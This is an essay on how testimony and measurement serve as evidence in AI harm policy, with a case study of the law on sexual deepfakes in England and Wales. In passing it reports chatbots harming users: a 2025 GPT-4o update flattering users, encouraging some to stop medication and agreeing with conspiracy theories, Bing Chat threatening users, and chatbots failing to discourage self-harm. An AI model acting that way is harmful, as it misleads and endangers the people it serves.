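# Testimony from affected people as evidence in AI harm policymaking

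## Testimony and measurement as evidence of harm

Testimony about AI harm is an account that an injured person, or a close relative, gives to a body that makes or advises on policy. Parents have told legislators about their children's conversations with chatbots. People on benefits have told public inquiries about debts that a government computer system wrongly claimed they owed, and artists have written to ministers about companies that trained AI models on their work without asking. Systematic measurement is evidence that researchers or officials gather from a defined population by a fixed procedure, such as a survey, an audit of a system's past decisions, or a benchmark (a standard set of test questions for an AI model). Policymakers receive both, and much of the argument over AI policy concerns how much weight each should get.

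### Four questions

A policymaker who hears that a system is hurting people has to find out whether the harm occurs, how often, whether the system caused it, and which remedy would work.

One verified account is enough to show that a harm occurs. Suppose a woman produces the letter that refused her a housing benefit, the log of the software that generated the refusal, and papers proving that she qualified. Her case shows that the software has refused at least one qualified person, however many other applicants are satisfied. Accounts can also reveal failures that designers did not think to test for. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and users began to post examples of the chatbot encouraging people to stop taking their medication and agreeing with conspiracy theories. OpenAI had missed the problem before release and withdrew the update about a week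 later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) takes the episode as a sign that users' reports uncover faults nobody had thought to look for. If an act is wrong every time someone commits it, a parliament can prohibit it without knowing how often it happens, since the rate matters mainly for deciding how many police officers to assign.

For most other rules, the rate matters a great deal. The refusal letter could come from a fault that affects half of all applicants or from an error that affected only one. As Dai and colleagues note, one person's bad experience does not by itself imply a problem with the system. Calculating a rate from cases requires knowing how many people were exposed to the system, which a witness normally has no way of knowing.

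Showing that an AI system caused harm requires comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened without the system. For the refused applicant, the case file may be enough, because the software issued the decision and the log records the rule it applied. Causation is harder to establish when a teenager confides in a chatbot for months and then harms himself. His parents can truthfully report every message, but the chatbot is one influence among others, such as illness, school or a breakup, and his history alone can't show how much each contributed. Researchers can estimate the chatbot's effect by comparing many users with otherwise similar non-users or, better, by running a randomized trial. Even then, they learn the average effect and may not be able to say with confidence whether the chatbot caused this boy's self-harm.

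Witnesses often have a remedy in mind, and a witness may be right that a warning or an age check would have protected her. Finding out whether it would protect others, and how it would burden people who use the system without trouble and weren't invited to speak, requires a trial or at least a comparison of places with and without the rule. Witnesses do help with the design of remedies, because someone who has spent a year in an appeals process knows which forms go unanswered.

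### What a hundred reports can mean

If 100 of a system's million users report the same harm, the number of people harmed is 100 divided by the reporting rate, which is the share of harmed people who report it.

| Reporting rate | People harmed | Share of all users |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 10% |

A hundred letters reporting harm could mean that 1,000 people were harmed or 100,000, depending on what share of them wrote. At the low end, a regulator has a rare fault to repair, and at the high end it should probably switch the system off. Reading the letters more carefully does not narrow the range, because nothing in them shows how many people never wrote. Collecting more letters does not help much either, since a campaign that raises the total from 100 to 500 has most likely raised the reporting rate without changing the amount of harm.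 Mistaken reports matter less than the unknown reporting rate, though they tend to dominate arguments about anecdotal evidence. If 20 of the 100 letters are wrong, the range shifts to 800–80,000, which is a small change beside a hundredfold uncertainty, although if nearly all of them are wrong there may be no harm to count.

The same difficulty affects trends. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report, how many people use the system, and how often each use does harm. A change in any of these can double the number of reports. The paper recommends estimating use and harm separately, looking at changes more than absolute numbers (because a constant bias cancels out of a trend), and giving no answer when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude.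 The range in the example above spans exactly two.

They also tried the method on a real question, the number of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage suicide or self-harm among American users who had sought support. In a public database of AI incidents, they found two matching entries for 2024, covering two cases, and twelve for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Only six of the twelve were individual cases, so counting only individual stories would have put the 2025 figure at six. The others were safety tests and composite entries, one of which relied on a statement by OpenAI about its own users.

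Reports can support firmer conclusions when researchers know something about reporting behaviour. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) sets out conditions under which researchers can use reports to identify which groups a system harms more than others.

### Who reaches the hearing

An injured person can drop out at several points before a committee hears from her, so the reporting rate is the product of the rates at which people get past each point. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1981), Felstiner, Abel and Sarat divided the early part of this path into naming (seeing that one has suffered an injury), blaming (holding someone responsible) and claiming (asking for a remedy). They observed that formal disputes make up a tiny fraction of the events that could have become disputes.

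Many people harmed by automated systems never get as far as naming the harm. Anna Lenhart compares these systems with medicine in *The Federal Government Should Pilot a Decision Subject Representative Program* (2026), which calls for agencies to recruit representatives of the people such systems judge. A patient usually knows she is taking a drug, she argues, while a person may not know that an automated decision was made about her. A rejected job applicant sees only a polite email. If she suspects that something went wrong, she still has to connect it with software, when the employer, the economy and her own interview are all easier explanations.

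To testify, affected people also need time, some command of the official language, and freedom from fear of an employer or a benefits office. Some have signed settlements that forbid them to speak. Children rarely speak for themselves. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, every account came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform rather than directly from a child.

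Campaigns, charities, unions and law firms pick from those who remain. The testimony they collect leans towards cases that are clear, well documented and sympathetic, and towards injuries that fit the remedy the organisation wants. This selection need not be dishonest, since any good lawyer leads with strong cases, and the organisation often does useful checking that a committee has no staff for. But legislators see only the selected cases, and don't know how many others there were or what they involved. The committee then makes its own selection, with room for only a few witnesses, and considers who speaks well and can travel on a weekday.

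In a hypothetical case, a system harms 10,000 people and half of them notice. One in five of those who notice connects the injury with the system, and one in ten of those is able and willing to come forward. That leaves 100 reports, a reporting rate of 1%. A charity presents ten of them and a committee hears two. If, among people who speak the official language poorly, only one in a hundred of those who make the connection can come forward, that group sends a tenth as many reports for the same amount of harm, and a reader of the reports would wrongly conclude that the system harms it less.

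### Reliability

Reliability is the degree to which a hearer can depend on an account being accurate, and even an honest witness can be unreliable. People rebuild a memory as they retell it, and they absorb what they have since read or heard from others in the same position. They tend to get dates, sequence and exact words wrong before they get the central event wrong. Their accounts of what caused the harm are less reliable still. A claimant is the best available authority on what she received in the post and what it did to her family. When she adds that "the algorithm" refused her, she is guessing about how the decision was made, since a caseworker may have overruled the software or a minister may have set the threshold it applied.

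Documents can make up for much of the weakness of recollection. Harms from software often leave better records than most injuries do, such as chat logs, screenshots and timestamped decisions, and one such record can verify a person's recollection. But the company or agency often holds the full version.

Courts also use oaths and cross-examination to test testimony. An oath deters lying by exposing liars to prosecution, but it does nothing about honest error. Cross-examination gives an opponent with a motive to find mistakes the chance to do so. Legislative hearings look similar, but committee members seldom press a grieving parent the way a defence lawyer would, and nobody questions people who reply to a consultation in writing. A hearing is therefore a weaker test than a trial. However, a committee convicts nobody, so it needs less proof. When many accounts are available, it can also compare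 them, which a court often cannot do. Ten people who never met and describe the same fault provide much better evidence than ten who filled in the same campaign's form.

### Selection in measurement

Measurement is selected, as testimony is, because somebody chooses what to measure, pays for the work and holds the data. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how this biases the evidence about AI. Large technology companies publish a substantial share of the field's research and fund or have employed many of its academics. Researchers study what is easy to study. For example, developers can train a language model to stop making openly hostile remarks about a group and can measure their success, while subtler associations in its choice of words persist and attract less attention. Companies also disclose what suits them. After users found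 in February 2023 that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, Microsoft patched the product and never published a report on what had gone wrong.

Incident databases inherit faults from both testimony and measurement, though they look neutral. They draw largely on news coverage. The two databases used in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) define an incident as a single event, so they are unlikely to include an injury that builds up over months, such as growing dependence on a companion chatbot. The number of articles a database holds on an incident is also a poor guide to public concern. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of the AI Incident Database, found that one prolific volunteer often submits most of the articles on a given case. One such volunteer reported stopping when new articles added nothing or when time ran out.

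The water crisis in Flint, Michigan, which the philosopher Olúfémi Táíwò describes in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, is a clear case outside AI of testimony helping to correct an official measurement. The city changed its water source in April 2014, and within a month residents reported discoloured water with an alarming smell. The state's environmental agency, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe. It later produced a report that kept lead levels within the federal limit by leaving out two contaminated samples. The residents prevailed by finding scientists with laboratories, handing out sampling kits to their neighbours, and producing a rival measurement. Their complaints had helped them and the scientists decide where to look.

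### Legitimacy

Another argument for hearing affected people is that a public body is about to make a rule that binds them, so it should hear them even if it learns nothing new. This argument concerns legitimacy, meaning the grounds on which people subject to a rule can accept how it was made.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker made part of that argument precise. Her chapter *Testimonial Injustice* (2007) describes the wrong a hearer does to a speaker by giving her less credibility than she deserves, out of prejudice. Her main example is the trial in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a black defendant, although the evidence shows that he could not have inflicted the injuries. In addition to convicting him unjustly, the jurors wrong him as someone capable of knowing and telling the truth. In an extreme form of this injustice, nobody thinks to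 ask people of a certain kind at all. Her related concept, hermeneutical injustice, covers people who cannot make an experience understood because their group has had little part in shaping the shared vocabulary. It fits the early stages of selection well, because people can hardly name an injury that their society has no word for.

Fricker's concept of testimonial injustice is narrower than people sometimes take it to be. It excludes innocent mistakes about a speaker. She says hearers should match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth, so no one is entitled to automatic belief. An official who files a benefit claimant's letter under "probable fraud" because of where she lives does her a testimonial injustice, but an official who believes every word and replies that one case does not establish a rate does not.

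Others go further and treat closeness to a harm as expertise. Styles, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the "Human in the Loop"*, argue that the communities an AI system hurts tend to recognise the problem first, and that institutions dismiss their accounts as anecdotal until the damage is widespread. Their organisation, Measure, held five meetings with about 409 residents of Austin, Texas, and by its own account the resulting briefs informed the city's AI policy recommendations. Lenhart describes a better documented precedent. The US Food and Drug Administration placed its first patient representative on an advisory committee in 1993 and now trains and pays more than 200 of them. Staff there describe what patients add as "a value judgment overlay" on the clinical data. This seems to me the strongest reason to hear affected people, because some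 questions in AI policy also require value judgments. For example, a test can establish that a fraud detector wrongly flags 4% of honest claimants, but not whether that rate is acceptable.

One objection to relying on testimony is that the people who give it may not be representative. Táíwò observes that the people worst hit by injustice are disproportionately in prison, out of work or offline, and that those who gain access to influential settings usually do so because of ways in which they differ from the rest of their group. Deferring to them therefore lets the group's most advantaged members speak for it. Groups with well-funded charities also get heard while others do not, and people who benefit from a system seldom testify about it. A vivid story may also get more weight than it deserves, a possibility researchers have tested in experiments on legislators. Lenhart acknowledges that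 a public body can hold a hearing after it has already made its decision, which she calls "participation washing". She answers the charge of unrepresentativeness by pointing out that patient representatives often belong to online communities and bring other people's experience with them. That helps, but it does not answer Táíwò, because much the same selection determines who joins those communities. His objection counts heavily against treating a witness as a delegate for everyone like her, but much less against hearing her testimony about her own case.

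### Three procedures

Law commissions, parliamentary committees and impact assessors take in evidence differently, and each lets selection in at a different door.

A law commission is an independent body that reviews areas of law and recommends reforms. The one for England and Wales typically publishes a consultation paper with provisional proposals and numbered questions, invites written replies from anyone, meets interested groups, and then issues a final report that the government may accept or ignore. Respondents select themselves, and long technical questions favour lawyers and organisations. In a parliamentary inquiry, a committee publishes its terms of reference, calls for written evidence, and chooses a small number of people to answer questions in public before it reports. An impact assessment is a structured forecast that officials, or the organisation deploying a system, make before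 a law or system takes effect. It consists mainly of estimates of costs and benefits, and includes testimony only if the assessor asks for it. Because the system is not yet running, the relevant witnesses are people who have lived with a similar one.

A process open to everyone can still filter out individuals' testimony. In the United States, agencies invite public comments on proposed rules. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. They excluded 10,452 attachments of less than two pages as unlikely to contain substantive evidence, and individuals had written 8,327 of those. Among the 2,664 comments they kept, individuals cited 38% fewer sources than businesses did at equal length. The study measures citations, and the researchers state that personal narrative is a different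 kind of evidence. Regulators may not treat it as evidence. The researchers mention a survey in which former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

### How much evidence regulation needs

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen co-authors published an article calling for AI policy based on science and evidence. They argued that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard if policymakers want to pursue "highly committal" measures. Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that such a standard can be self-defeating, because the existing evidence is skewed in the ways described above and a government that waits for better evidence before demanding any transparency from companies will not get that evidence. They also noted that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research for decades to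 postpone regulation, and they criticised the article for leaving out the industry ties of five of its authors.

They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. They argue that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not a decisive one, but that it is a reason to adopt a process rule quickly, because the rule produces the missing evidence at modest cost. They list fifteen process measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. They answer the objection that this information would lead to heavier regulation later by saying that it would do so only by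 persuading people.

In the summer of 2025, Bommasani and a larger group set out a fuller position, this time with industry ties disclosed. They acknowledged that calls for evidence have served to justify inaction, and they asked governments to require more disclosure, monitor harms after release and protect independent researchers. A narrower dispute remains. Bommasani's group wants policy to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what existing tools already allow, and distrusts using the amount of computing power used in training to trigger legal duties. Casper and colleagues accept that computing power is a crude proxy but defend it for process rules, since an error would mean some unnecessary paperwork.

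A few verified accounts are good grounds for procedural requirements, such as making a company keep records, report incidents and open its system to auditors, but usually poor grounds for substantive decisions, such as choosing between an age limit and a ban. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, a 2026 position paper, applies a similar rule to a different kind of weak evidence, studies that ascribe humanlike motives to AI models. It argues that preliminary findings can justify monitoring and follow-up, provided nobody describes them as settled.

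Neither side says much about how injured people could report harm. The fifteen measures and the laws that followed make developers responsible for reporting incidents. According to Mengesha and colleagues, as of May 2026 only the European Union, California and New York (from 2027) had passed laws requiring AI-specific incident reports. The two state laws apply only to a handful of developers of the most advanced models. They cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control, and they do not require the reports to be published. California's law therefore does not require a report when an algorithm wrongly denies someone benefits.

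## The law on sexual deepfakes in England and Wales

A sexual deepfake is an image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act that never took place. People make them by putting someone's face on a pornographic performer's body, or by using an app to "nudify" an ordinary photograph, which replaces the clothes with an invented naked body. In England and Wales, the Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share one without the consent of the person shown. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create one or to ask somebody else to, and this offence came into force on 6 February 2026.

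The Law Commission had recommended the first change in 2022 and advised against the second. Parliament rejected that advice after a campaign built largely around one woman's experience. Both the Commission and the campaigners had listened to victims, but they disagreed about whether making an image that nobody else sees is harmful enough to be a crime.

### Offences made for single cases

When the Ministry of Justice asked the Law Commission in 2019 to review the law on intimate images, Parliament had been adding offences one at a time for sixteen years. A 2003 voyeurism offence covered filming someone, for sexual gratification, during a private act in a place where they could reasonably expect privacy. A 2015 offence, aimed at what the press called revenge porn, covered sharing a private sexual image with intent to distress the person in it, but did not cover images that someone had altered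 to make them sexual.

Two further offences each began with one woman's experience. Gina Martin reported that someone had taken a photo up her skirt at a festival, and learned that this was not a crime because people cannot expect privacy at a festival. She campaigned, and Parliament made "upskirting" an offence. Julia Cooper had the same experience after someone photographed her breastfeeding in a park, and Parliament made that an offence too. The impact assessment for the Law Commission's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022) lists acts that these two laws did not cover. It was still legal to photograph down a woman's top, or to photograph someone during a sexual assault in public or in a public changing room. These acts fell outside the voyeurism offence for the same reason as Martin's and Cooper's cases, and Parliament had changed the law only for the specific acts the two women had experienced.

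Martin and Cooper were each right about the gap she found, and prosecutors completed cases against 63 defendants in the first two years of the upskirting offence. But an account of one injury does not identify the other injuries that the same law permits. Somebody has to review the law to find them. The legislators who responded to Martin and Cooper did not do this, but a law commission has the time to. The piecemeal additions also led to inconsistent treatment of victims. The Commission gave the example of a man who secretly films one woman, steals another's pictures from her phone, and posts both sets online to hurt them. The first woman had a right to lifelong anonymity and the second did not, because their cases fell under different Acts.

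### The consultation

The Law Commission published its proposals on 26 February 2021 and took written replies until 27 May. According to its project page, *Taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent*, the terms of reference included technology that creates realistic sexual images as well as ordinary photographs. The Commission received 354 written responses, from members of the public, police, judges, doctors, academics and victim support groups, and held seven consultation events and a round table on children. The response was small and fairly expert compared with the thousands of replies the government later received to its consultation on AI and copyright.

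More than 300 respondents supported an offence of taking or sharing an intimate image without consent whatever the motive, according to the summary of the Law Commission's final report, *Intimate Image Abuse*. That is about 85%, but the figure doesn't measure public opinion, because respondents chose to take part and campaigners helped them do so. Three weeks before the deadline, the law professors Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley published a *Policy Briefing on Law Commission Consultation on Intimate Image Abuse* (2021), which listed their positions by the Commission's question numbers. The End Violence Against Women Coalition, an alliance of women's organisations, submitted its own *Intimate Image Abuse Consultation response* (2021).

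The content of the responses mattered more than their number. All the existing offences required proof of a particular motive, either sexual gratification or a wish to humiliate, alarm or distress. Respondents described people who took or shared images as a joke, for money, to trade for other images or to impress friends, and said that the harm was the same. Prosecutors could not charge someone who admitted sharing a picture unless they could prove one of the listed motives. One credible example of each kind was enough to show that the law was too narrow, and a survey would not have shown this any better. Respondents also told the Commission about cameras hidden in toilet cubicles and holiday lets, where it was often impossible to show that the device had recorded anyone, so the Commission proposed an offence of installing the equipment.

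Respondents also described harm from images outside the Commission's definition of an intimate image, which covers images that are sexual, nude or partly nude, or that show someone using the toilet. In some families and communities, a much more ordinary picture can put a woman in danger. In recommendations reprinted by Barnold Law (2022), a legal blog, the Commission asks the government to consider further offences for people who expose someone to serious harm in an abusive relationship, and asks prosecutors to include intimate images in their guidance on so-called honour-based abuse. The Commission later passed a summary of this evidence to a parliamentary committee.

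The Commission's final report, published on 7 July 2022, proposed a basic offence of taking or sharing an intimate image without consent and without a reasonable belief in consent. It would be triable only by magistrates and carry up to six months in prison. Three more serious offences, with maximum sentences of two or three years, would cover taking or sharing an image for sexual gratification, taking or sharing one to humiliate, alarm or distress, and threatening to share one. The sharing offences would apply to deepfakes as they do to photographs. Threatening to share an image would be a crime even if the image did not exist.

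### Three headline figures

The Commission began its summary with three statistics. Police recorded at least 28,201 reports of people sharing private sexual images without consent between April 2015 and December 2021; 1 in 14 adults had experienced a threat to share intimate images; and a website that "strips" photographs of women received 38 million hits in eight months of 2021.

The police figure came from RADAR AI, a data journalism service that obtained figures from 34 of the 43 forces through freedom of information requests. It includes only reported cases, and the Commission acknowledged that support organisations believed most victims did not go to the police. Only 6.2% of the reports, about 1,750, led to a charge or a court summons. The low rate fits the respondents' complaint that the motive requirement stopped prosecutions, though it could also reflect victims who withdrew or images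 that police could not trace.

The second figure is a prevalence, the share of a population that has experienced a harm. It comes from a survey of 2,060 adults that the domestic abuse charity Refuge published in 2020. Refuge had campaigned to make threats a crime, but its survey could find people who had never told anyone. The Commission repeated the claim that 1 in 14 adults in England and Wales was equivalent to 4.4 million people, but with about 47 million adults, 1 in 14 is roughly 3.4 million. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error would run from about 2.8 to 3.9 million.

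None of the three figures was a count of people depicted in deepfakes. The police reports concerned an offence that excluded altered images, Refuge had asked about threats in general, and a website's hits include repeat visits by the same users. The Commission cited a press report of "thousands" of victims of a single nudifying tool and said it did not know how many of the resulting images had been shared. It therefore had no estimate of how often people shared deepfakes when it recommended making this a crime. That was reasonable, because it argued that sharing a deepfake is wrong in the same way as sharing a stolen photograph.

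### Why sharing and not making

The Commission concluded that it should not be an offence "simply to 'make'" an intimate image, including a deepfake, without the consent of the person shown (quoted by Joshua Ward of the University of Edinburgh in *The Weaponisation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2025). Colette Allen, who presents on a media law podcast, set out its reasoning and her objections in a comment for the blog Inforrm. The Commission accepted that making such an image violates the subject's sexual autonomy. But it held that the harm becomes serious only when someone shares the image, and that a woman who never learns of it suffers little or no harm. It also judged that a making offence would restrict the maker's freedom of expression out of proportion to the harm it would prevent.

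Allen found this inconsistent with the rest of the report. The Commission had recommended that prosecutors should not have to prove harm in any intimate image case, since such harm is hard to define and requiring proof would make sound prosecutions fail. In her view, this implied that the wrong lay in the act itself, and that the same should hold for making a deepfake. But Parliament can prohibit a type of conduct because it usually does harm without requiring prosecutors to prove harm each time, as it does with drunk driving.

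Her comparison with secret filming is more damaging. The Commission wanted to punish a man who films a woman undressing even if she never finds out. It distinguished deepfakes by saying that filming violates privacy more tangibly, because it captures her real body. That difference is real, but it concerns the kind of wrong, not what the victim knows. Once the Commission had accepted that a woman can be seriously wronged without knowing it, her ignorance could not excuse the maker of a deepfake. Its position then depended on a judgment about how much worse it is to look at a real body than at a convincing fake.

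McGlynn, a professor at Durham University who had worked with many victims, disputed that judgment. In *Deepfake porn* (2024) she argued that creating the image is itself a violation, and that it differs from a private sexual fantasy because the maker produces a file that he or a hacker could release at any time. In *The 'new voyeurism'* (2025), she and Rüya Tuna Toparlak described the practice as a new form of voyeurism. Allen and McGlynn also answered the free expression argument by saying that women who fear that anyone can turn their holiday photographs into pornography post less or leave public life, so the law protected the maker's expression over theirs. Neither cites a measurement of how many women withdraw because of deepfakes in particular, though Allen relies on research by Jonathon Penney, who found that online abuse chills women's speech more than men's.

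Victims' testimony could settle less of this dispute than both sides' use of it might suggest. The Commission's claim was about women who do not know that an image exists, and they cannot give evidence about it. Women who can describe the effect of a deepfake have all found out about it, usually because somebody shared it or told them, so their distress cannot show whether the image did harm while it was still secret. Testimony can support a different argument, which McGlynn made in a briefing for peers in November 2024, that women who have never been deepfaked live with the threat because any acquaintance could do it unseen. Surveys can test that claim. The briefing cites one from 2024 in which 91% of the women who responded thought deepfakes threatened women's safety. However, it was published by the magazine Glamour, which is part of the campaign, and a belief that deepfakes threaten women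 in general is weaker evidence for McGlynn's claim than a change in women's behaviour would be.

The remaining argument is that if a fair share of secret images eventually leak, an offence of making deepfakes prevents harm even on the Commission's own view. Researchers could in principle estimate that share by surveying people who admit to making deepfakes and asking what happened to the files. Neither side offered such an estimate.

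### The price of reform

A law's impact assessment is largely an accounting exercise, unlike one for a deployed system such as Amsterdam's welfare fraud model. Officials at the Law Commission calculated that the reforms would leave society £26.09 million worse off over ten years, with a range of £17.97 million to £39.21 million. All of this is the cost to the justice system, which they expected to be about £3.14 million a year for court staff, prison places and legal aid for the extra cases. They entered "n/a" in the column for benefits and described the benefits in words: fewer victims, better treatment in court and more confidence in the police.

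On the figures alone, the best option would be to leave the law as it is, which by definition costs nothing. The next best would be a minor package of anonymity and court protections, at £2.39 million, and the Commission's preferred reform would come last. The Commission recommended that reform anyway, so the figures did not decide the matter.

The assessors could have priced some of the benefit from their own material. They took the Home Office's estimate of the emotional harm caused by "other sexual offences", £3,700 per victim in 2015/16 prices, as the nearest match. As an illustration, they calculated that if the new basic offence deterred just 1% of the conduct that people report, 96 fewer people a year would suffer, saving over £400,000. On those numbers, the reform pays for itself if it prevents a little under 8% of reported cases. Nobody had measured the deterrent effect of the earlier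 offences, so it is unknown whether the reform would prevent that many. The break-even point is still more useful to a minister than the £26 million figure alone, and it leaves out victims who never go to the police.

The cost estimate also contains a mistake. To predict future cases, the assessors scaled the 28,200 police reports up from 34 forces to 43 and divided by five years, but the reports cover April 2015 to December 2021, which is six years and nine months. Dividing by the right period cuts the forecast of annual reports from 9,630 to about 7,140 and the ten-year cost from £26 million to about £21 million. Reports were probably rising, so a simple average may be too low for later years. The error strengthened the case for doing nothing, but it seems to have had no effect on the outcome.

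In November 2022 the government said it would implement the Commission's recommendations, and the Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share or threaten to share intimate images, including deepfakes. The Act did not replace the patchwork of offences on taking images that the Commission had criticised. In *The Journal of Criminal Law*, Welsh judged the new offences an improvement but incomplete, and expected them to confuse the police response to women whose partners abuse them in this way.

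### The parliamentary inquiry

The House of Commons Women and Equalities Committee opened an inquiry into intimate image abuse on 28 March 2024. Georgia Harrison, a television personality, gave evidence on 8 May. Her former partner had gone to prison the year before for publishing a video of them having sex, which he had filmed without her consent. Her account was unusually reliable, since a jury had already tested its central facts. It was also atypical, because she was famous and her case had ended in a conviction, at a time when about one police report in sixteen led to a charge. She could describe how a video spreads and what it is like to get it removed, but her video was real, so she could not give first-hand evidence on whether making a deepfake should be a crime.

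Case numbers from the Revenge Porn Helpline, which the charity South West Grid for Learning runs for victims, were another kind of evidence. Ward cites the committee's report, which gives 1,600 cases in 2019, double that in 2020 and nearly 19,000 in 2023. He describes the rise as evidence that the law was failing to protect the public. An increase of that size is hard to dismiss, but helpline cases rise when more people know about the helpline, and these were years of television coverage, new offences and a celebrity trial. The figures also include every kind of intimate image abuse. They show how much help people were asking for, which a committee needs to know when it considers funding the helpline, but they do not measure the growth in abuse, let alone in deepfakes.

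UK Parliament's *Tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2025) dates the committee's report to 5 March 2025, and the government replied on 20 May. Ministers had already put a creation offence into a bill, so the committee's conclusions came too late to bring it about, but the written evidence it collected arrived in time. In January 2025 McGlynn and her colleague Gemma Davies sent the committee an analysis of the law on people who ask others to make deepfakes for them, and the issue won support in the House of Lords before the committee reported.

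### Jodie and the creation offence

One victim, who uses the name Jodie in public, learned from an anonymous email that there were deepfakes of her online. She discovered that the man responsible had been a close friend for years. Several of her female friends were also victims. She felt suicidal afterwards. She told her story in a BBC radio documentary and joined a coalition with End Violence Against Women, Glamour and the campaign group #NotYourPorn, with McGlynn as its legal expert. Ward counted more than 70,500 signatures on the petition she and #NotYourPorn started.

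Jodie's friend had posted her pictures and personal details on a forum, where someone else made the deepfakes. A law against creating deepfakes would have covered the stranger who made them, if the police could find him and he lived in the country, but might have missed the friend. McGlynn pointed out that general laws on assisting crime cover some requests of this kind, but their reach is unclear when the person who carries them out is abroad. Testimony is good at revealing such gaps. Jodie's case showed that people do commission deepfakes of their friends, and lawyers could then check the draft law against it and see that it would fail.

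Ministers had begun to act before Parliament heard of her. In April 2024, the Conservative government proposed a creation offence that required proof of motive. The proposal lapsed when the prime minister called an election, and Labour then promised a ban in its manifesto. Charlotte Owen, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, did not wait for the new government to act. She introduced the Non-Consensual Sexually Explicit Images and Videos (Offences) Bill as a private member's bill, which a legislator proposes without government backing. It covered creating and soliciting deepfakes, and made lack of consent the only test, regardless of motive.

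At the main debate on 13 December 2024, Owen told the House that Jodie had inspired the solicitation offence and that she had introduced Jodie to many peers at a briefing the week before (Parallel Parliament). The Bishop of Leeds said he did not understand why ministers would not support the bill given their manifesto, and praised it for being written from victims' point of view (Church in Parliament). The minister, Lord Ponsonby, acknowledged "formidable support". The bill passed to the Commons but went no further that year, and UK Parliament's record still listed it as not enacted in September 2025.

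The government adopted most of its content instead. Queen Mary University of London's *Deepfakes and the law* describes the plan ministers announced on 7 January 2025 to create an offence in a forthcoming crime bill. Two weeks later they moved the offence to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was already before Parliament. Their version again required proof that the maker sought sexual gratification or meant to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, and at first they refused to cover requests. By the end of January they had agreed to cover them, and the offence Parliament passed requires no motive.

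The Law Commission supported the campaigners on motive. Its consultation had produced evidence that motive requirements let offenders escape, and the End Violence Against Women Coalition made the same point on the day the Commission reported. McGlynn added that police drop cases early when they know they will have to prove a motive. Ministers had defended the requirement by arguing that a trial about consent might expose a woman's sexual history. McGlynn replied that the new offence of sharing images, which the previous government had passed, also rested on consent, and nobody had thought that a reason to weaken it.

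Campaigners overcame the Commission's reasoning against a creation offence mainly by argument. Durham University's *Reforming criminal laws on deepfakes and image based sexual abuse* quotes Lord Browne of Ladyton, who recalled suggestions that no crime occurs until someone knows about, shares or sees the image. In reply, he read McGlynn's evidence to the House, calling it "so overwhelmingly persuasive". No one measured the harm of secret deepfakes between 2022 and 2025. Peers changed their minds about how to describe the wrong after meeting a victim and hearing a legal argument that supported her.

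It is harder to say how much of this Jodie caused. On the same Durham page, a Glamour editor traces every victory against image-based abuse in Britain back to McGlynn, but Glamour campaigned with McGlynn and Durham employs her. Jodie's influence is clearest on solicitation, where Owen named her as the inspiration, ministers first refused and then agreed within weeks, and the legal submission on the point dates from that same month. Both main parties had committed to the creation offence before she met the peers. She may have contributed to that commitment through the press, though the manifesto would probably have contained something similar without her.

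Unlike the upskirting and breastfeeding offences, the resulting law covers more than the cases that prompted it. Lawyers had consulted the Commission's work when drafting Owen's bill, and she told the House that her proposed offence of taking images would cover screenshots and future ways of capturing images. According to Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law*, written while the data bill was still in progress, creating a deepfake and requesting one would each carry up to six months in prison and an unlimited fine. Attempts to remove the prison sentence had failed.

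McGlynn listed places that had already made creating sexual deepfakes a crime, including the Australian state of Victoria in 2022, the Netherlands and South Korea. In 2023 a Dutch court sentenced a man who had made and distributed a deepfake to 180 hours of community service. She did not compare how common deepfakes were in these places before and after the change in law. Her best evidence that an offence has an effect was that the largest deepfake website and a nudifying app blocked British users after ministers announced the April 2024 proposal, though a determined user can get round such a block with a tool that disguises his location.

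### Where the growth figures came from

Campaigners paired Jodie's story with statistics on the growth of sexual deepfakes, many of which McGlynn's briefing collects. People later repeated these statistics in a careful tone quite different from that of their sources.

| Claim | Source | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake porn videos up 550% since 2019 | Home Security Heroes, a commercial website | Videos found online |
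| Traffic to the top 20 sites up 285%, 2020–2023 | Daily Mail | Monthly visits |
| Up 2,408% in a year | Graphika, a network analysis company | Spam posts linking to nudifying services |
| Up over 400% since 2017 | Revenge Porn Helpline | Cases brought to the helpline |

The 550% figure appears to come from comparing two different studies. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, a figure Ward also cites. Home Security Heroes counted 95,820 in 2023, an increase of 553%. If the 550% does come from this comparison, some of the rise may be due to different organisations doing the counting. Both totals also covered deepfake videos of every kind, although nearly all were pornographic.

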